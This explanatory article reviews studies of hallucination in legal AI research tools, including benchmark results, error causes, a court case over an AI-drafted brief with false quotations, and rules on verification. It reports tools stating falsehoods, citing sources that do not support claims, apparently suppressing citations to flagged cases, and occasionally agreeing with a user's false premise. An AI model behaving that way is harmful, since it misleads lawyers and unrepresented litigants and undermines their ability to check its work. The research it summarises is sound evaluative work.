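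Each check can miss errors. Lawyers use a citator, a service that flags overruled decisions, to see how later courts treated a case. But an AI tool may take a rule from an overruled case and link to a different case. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI gave a standard for abortion law from a case that the Supreme Court had overruled. It cited another case that merely described the standard, and that case had a positive citator symbol.

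Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool suppresses citations to cases flagged with a warning, which would leave readers with no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a place or date, 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers put the questions to three commercial RAG tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. On a sample of 48 answers, a second person's grades matched the original grades 85.4% of the time.

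An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim that the source did not support. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations, counted as incomplete. If someone asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "yes" is accurate with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, incomplete with no citation, and hallucinated with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

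| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The legal tools did better but fell well short of the "hallucination-free" citations that one company advertised. Practical Law's low hallucination rate partly reflects how often it gave incomplete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, about the same share as Westlaw's and more than twice that of Lexis+.

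The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would see an error in daily work. They also started a new conversation for each question, so the test doesn't show how much it would help if a lawyer noticed a problem and asked a follow-up question or changed the search.

### Which errors could a lawyer steer away from?

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, and inferred what had gone wrong. An answer could have more than one cause:

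| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Control over retrieval would therefore address more of Lexis+ AI's errors than Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them. In one answer, it attributed a company's promise about intellectual property to the court, although the cited passage was describing what the company had said. A user can correct this kind of error by reading the passage, but not by restricting the sources.

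Improving a search can require the legal knowledge that the user is looking for. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases because it failed to identify negligence as the real issue. A lawyer who knew this could add "negligence" to the query, but someone without a lawyer might not know to do so.

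The low figures in the last row contrast with the medical results on misleading input. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the false assumptions in the questions. But each assumption appeared only once, and nobody argued for it afterwards.

### What newer tests have found

The tools in the Stanford test have changed since 2024. LLRX, a legal research site, points out that the test predates both Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested newer features that compare laws across all US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a survey by government lawyers.

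Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64%. By the paper's error counts, the right answer was "yes" about 40–45% of the time, so always answering "no" would have scored 55–60%. The paper's figure of 50% for always answering "yes" doesn't fit those counts. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws that existed.

A research tool called STARA scored 83%, or 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, and they fully corrected only its score. Still, of the 181 laws that STARA seemed to have invented, 135 were real ones that the government lawyers had missed in more than six months of work.

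The study also includes a small test of source restriction. Lexis+ AI can survey every state or only three that the user selects. On 24 questions, switching from all states to three at a time changed 12 answers and raised accuracy from 66% to 83%. Each question had only two possible answers, so eight answers became right and four became wrong. The improvement might be partly due to chance, and elsewhere the paper describes accuracy in the two modes as comparable. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" to all 24 questions in both modes.

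The products also limited control. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut definitions that the questions depended on. STARA let them filter laws by wording before the search, but the filters sometimes excluded relevant laws that were phrased differently.

It's hard to tell from these scores whether legal tools have improved. The Stanford test used written answers to varied questions, while the later one used yes-or-no answers in a single field of law. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) likewise points out that evaluations of legal AI cover different tasks and that each describes particular tools at one moment.

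A test by the company Vals AI in October 2025 had more favourable results. It compared ChatGPT and three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with practising lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. All four products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. But Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw) and LexisNexis didn't take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) notes that the products got no follow-up prompts, so this test didn't measure steering either.

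### When the right case isn't there

A lawyer would know when to step in if the system reported that it couldn't find the right authority. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models do this, using 5,314 passages from American court decisions. Each passage cited a case, but the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) had been removed. The models had to pick the missing holding from five options or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right option with a similar holding from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

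Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Demir also tested four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages, but also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was present.

Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages. Unnecessary reviews, where a lawyer would have to check although the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If one wrong citation is as bad as $k$ unnecessary reviews, the second model is worth using when

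$$(18.4-9.4)\,k > 12.7-3.0$$

This is true when $k$ is above about 1.1. Most lawyers would probably accept the trade, because a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and a review takes only the time to look something up. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because Demir removed the right holding from 31% of the passages and real searches may fail less often. He also ran the ordinary models with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have changed their answers.

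### The lawyering trial

These tests score the tools rather than the work people do with them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned upper-level law students to use Vincent AI (a RAG tool for lawyers), o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) or no AI on six legal tasks. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025), this was the first randomised trial of the two technologies. Empirical Economics of AI's database entry on the study, *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, lists 127 students but carries a notice that it may contain errors.

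Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. If those gains came entirely from speed, a task that took an hour without AI would take between 26 and 40 minutes. The tools did especially well on persuasive letters and on analyzing complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

According to the abstract, o1-preview deepened the analysis and Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations. These strengths match the tools' designs, but the tools differed in more than retrieval, so the trial can't show that retrieval alone prevented hallucinations.

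Practising lawyers might save less time than the students if they verify everything they submit. Magesh and colleagues argue that checking every claim and citation by hand would undercut the efficiency these tools are meant to provide. Longer answers take more time to check, and in their test Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

The trial compared people who had different tools, so it doesn't show the effect of letting users remove sources, redirect the search or edit the reasoning. None of the legal studies described here compares two groups using the same tool when only one group has those controls. The test of Lexis+ AI's two survey modes comes closest, but the researchers chose the settings and measured the tool's answers instead of a lawyer's work.

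### Six hours of editing

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer revised an AI draft at length and still missed its errors. Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career, represented a man who had pleaded guilty to drug crimes and was appealing the longer sentence he received for leading others. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to the AI tool CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the appeal brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file.

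The federal appeals court became suspicious partly because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". It found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited for them, although every source was real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In the other case, *United States v. Anthony*, the court had removed an increase, but for a reason unrelated to the appeal.

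A text search of each source would have exposed the false quotations in minutes. The errors about *Washington* and *Anthony* would have taken longer to find, because Howe would have needed to read enough of each decision to understand the outcome. Howe admitted that he hadn't adequately checked the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

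Some lawyers have made more obvious mistakes. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the same court sanctioned two lawyers for more than 24 fake citations, among other misconduct, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but all of Howe's citations would have passed that check.

### What a count of court cases can tell us

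*AI Hallucination Cases* is Charlotin's public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions by judges who allegedly used AI. Demir counted 2,203 cases there on 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. In 933 of the total, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support.

Willison quotes the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who found in 2025 that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. They may find it hardest to check an answer, because they are less likely to know what a citator is or have access to one.

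Every case in the database is a failure of checking, since someone submitted the material to a court. But the total can't show how often checking fails. Let $N$ be the number of filings that people draft with AI, $e$ the share of drafts with a serious error, $m$ the share of those errors that the drafter misses, and $r$ the share of missed errors that a court notices and writes about. The number of cases is then roughly

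$$C = N \times e \times m \times r$$

Suppose people draft 100,000 filings with AI, 10% contain a serious error, drafters miss a tenth of those, and courts discuss half of the missed ones in writing. The database gains 500 cases. If use then quadruples and drafters become twice as careful, missing only a twentieth, it gains 1,000 cases, twice as many even though checking has improved.

Nobody knows the real values. The database omits errors that lawyers catch and errors that opponents and judges overlook. Courts may also notice invented cases more easily than misdescribed real ones, in which case the figure of 933 underrepresents misdescriptions.

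### What the rules ask of the person who checks

Most American states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with relevant technology, and rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise the work of assistants who aren't lawyers. The association's Formal Opinion 512 applies duties like these to generative AI, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* summarises it as requiring lawyers to verify all outputs. In *Farris*, the court held that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use, and that Howe had fallen short by leaving his staff to supervise the AI's work.

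Proposals in some states would make this duty more explicit. According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. California already requires its courts to have policies on generative AI that deal with invented material.

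Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. The high-risk category includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but it doesn't automatically include a law firm's research tool.

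Whether such duties reduce over-reliance is a separate question. In the earlier inequality, $p\,d\,L > c$, the threat of sanctions raises $L$, the loss from missing an error, which gives lawyers more reason to check. It doesn't raise $d$, the probability that a check catches the error, and a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will still miss a misstated holding. Researchers could test a new rule by checking a random sample of filings from before and after it took effect, including filings that no court had questioned.

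Better tools could make summaries easier to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies this idea to depositions, which are sworn statements that witnesses give before a trial. It treats hallucinations as unavoidable, and its method points the reader to facts that a summary has left out and claims that the original doesn't support.
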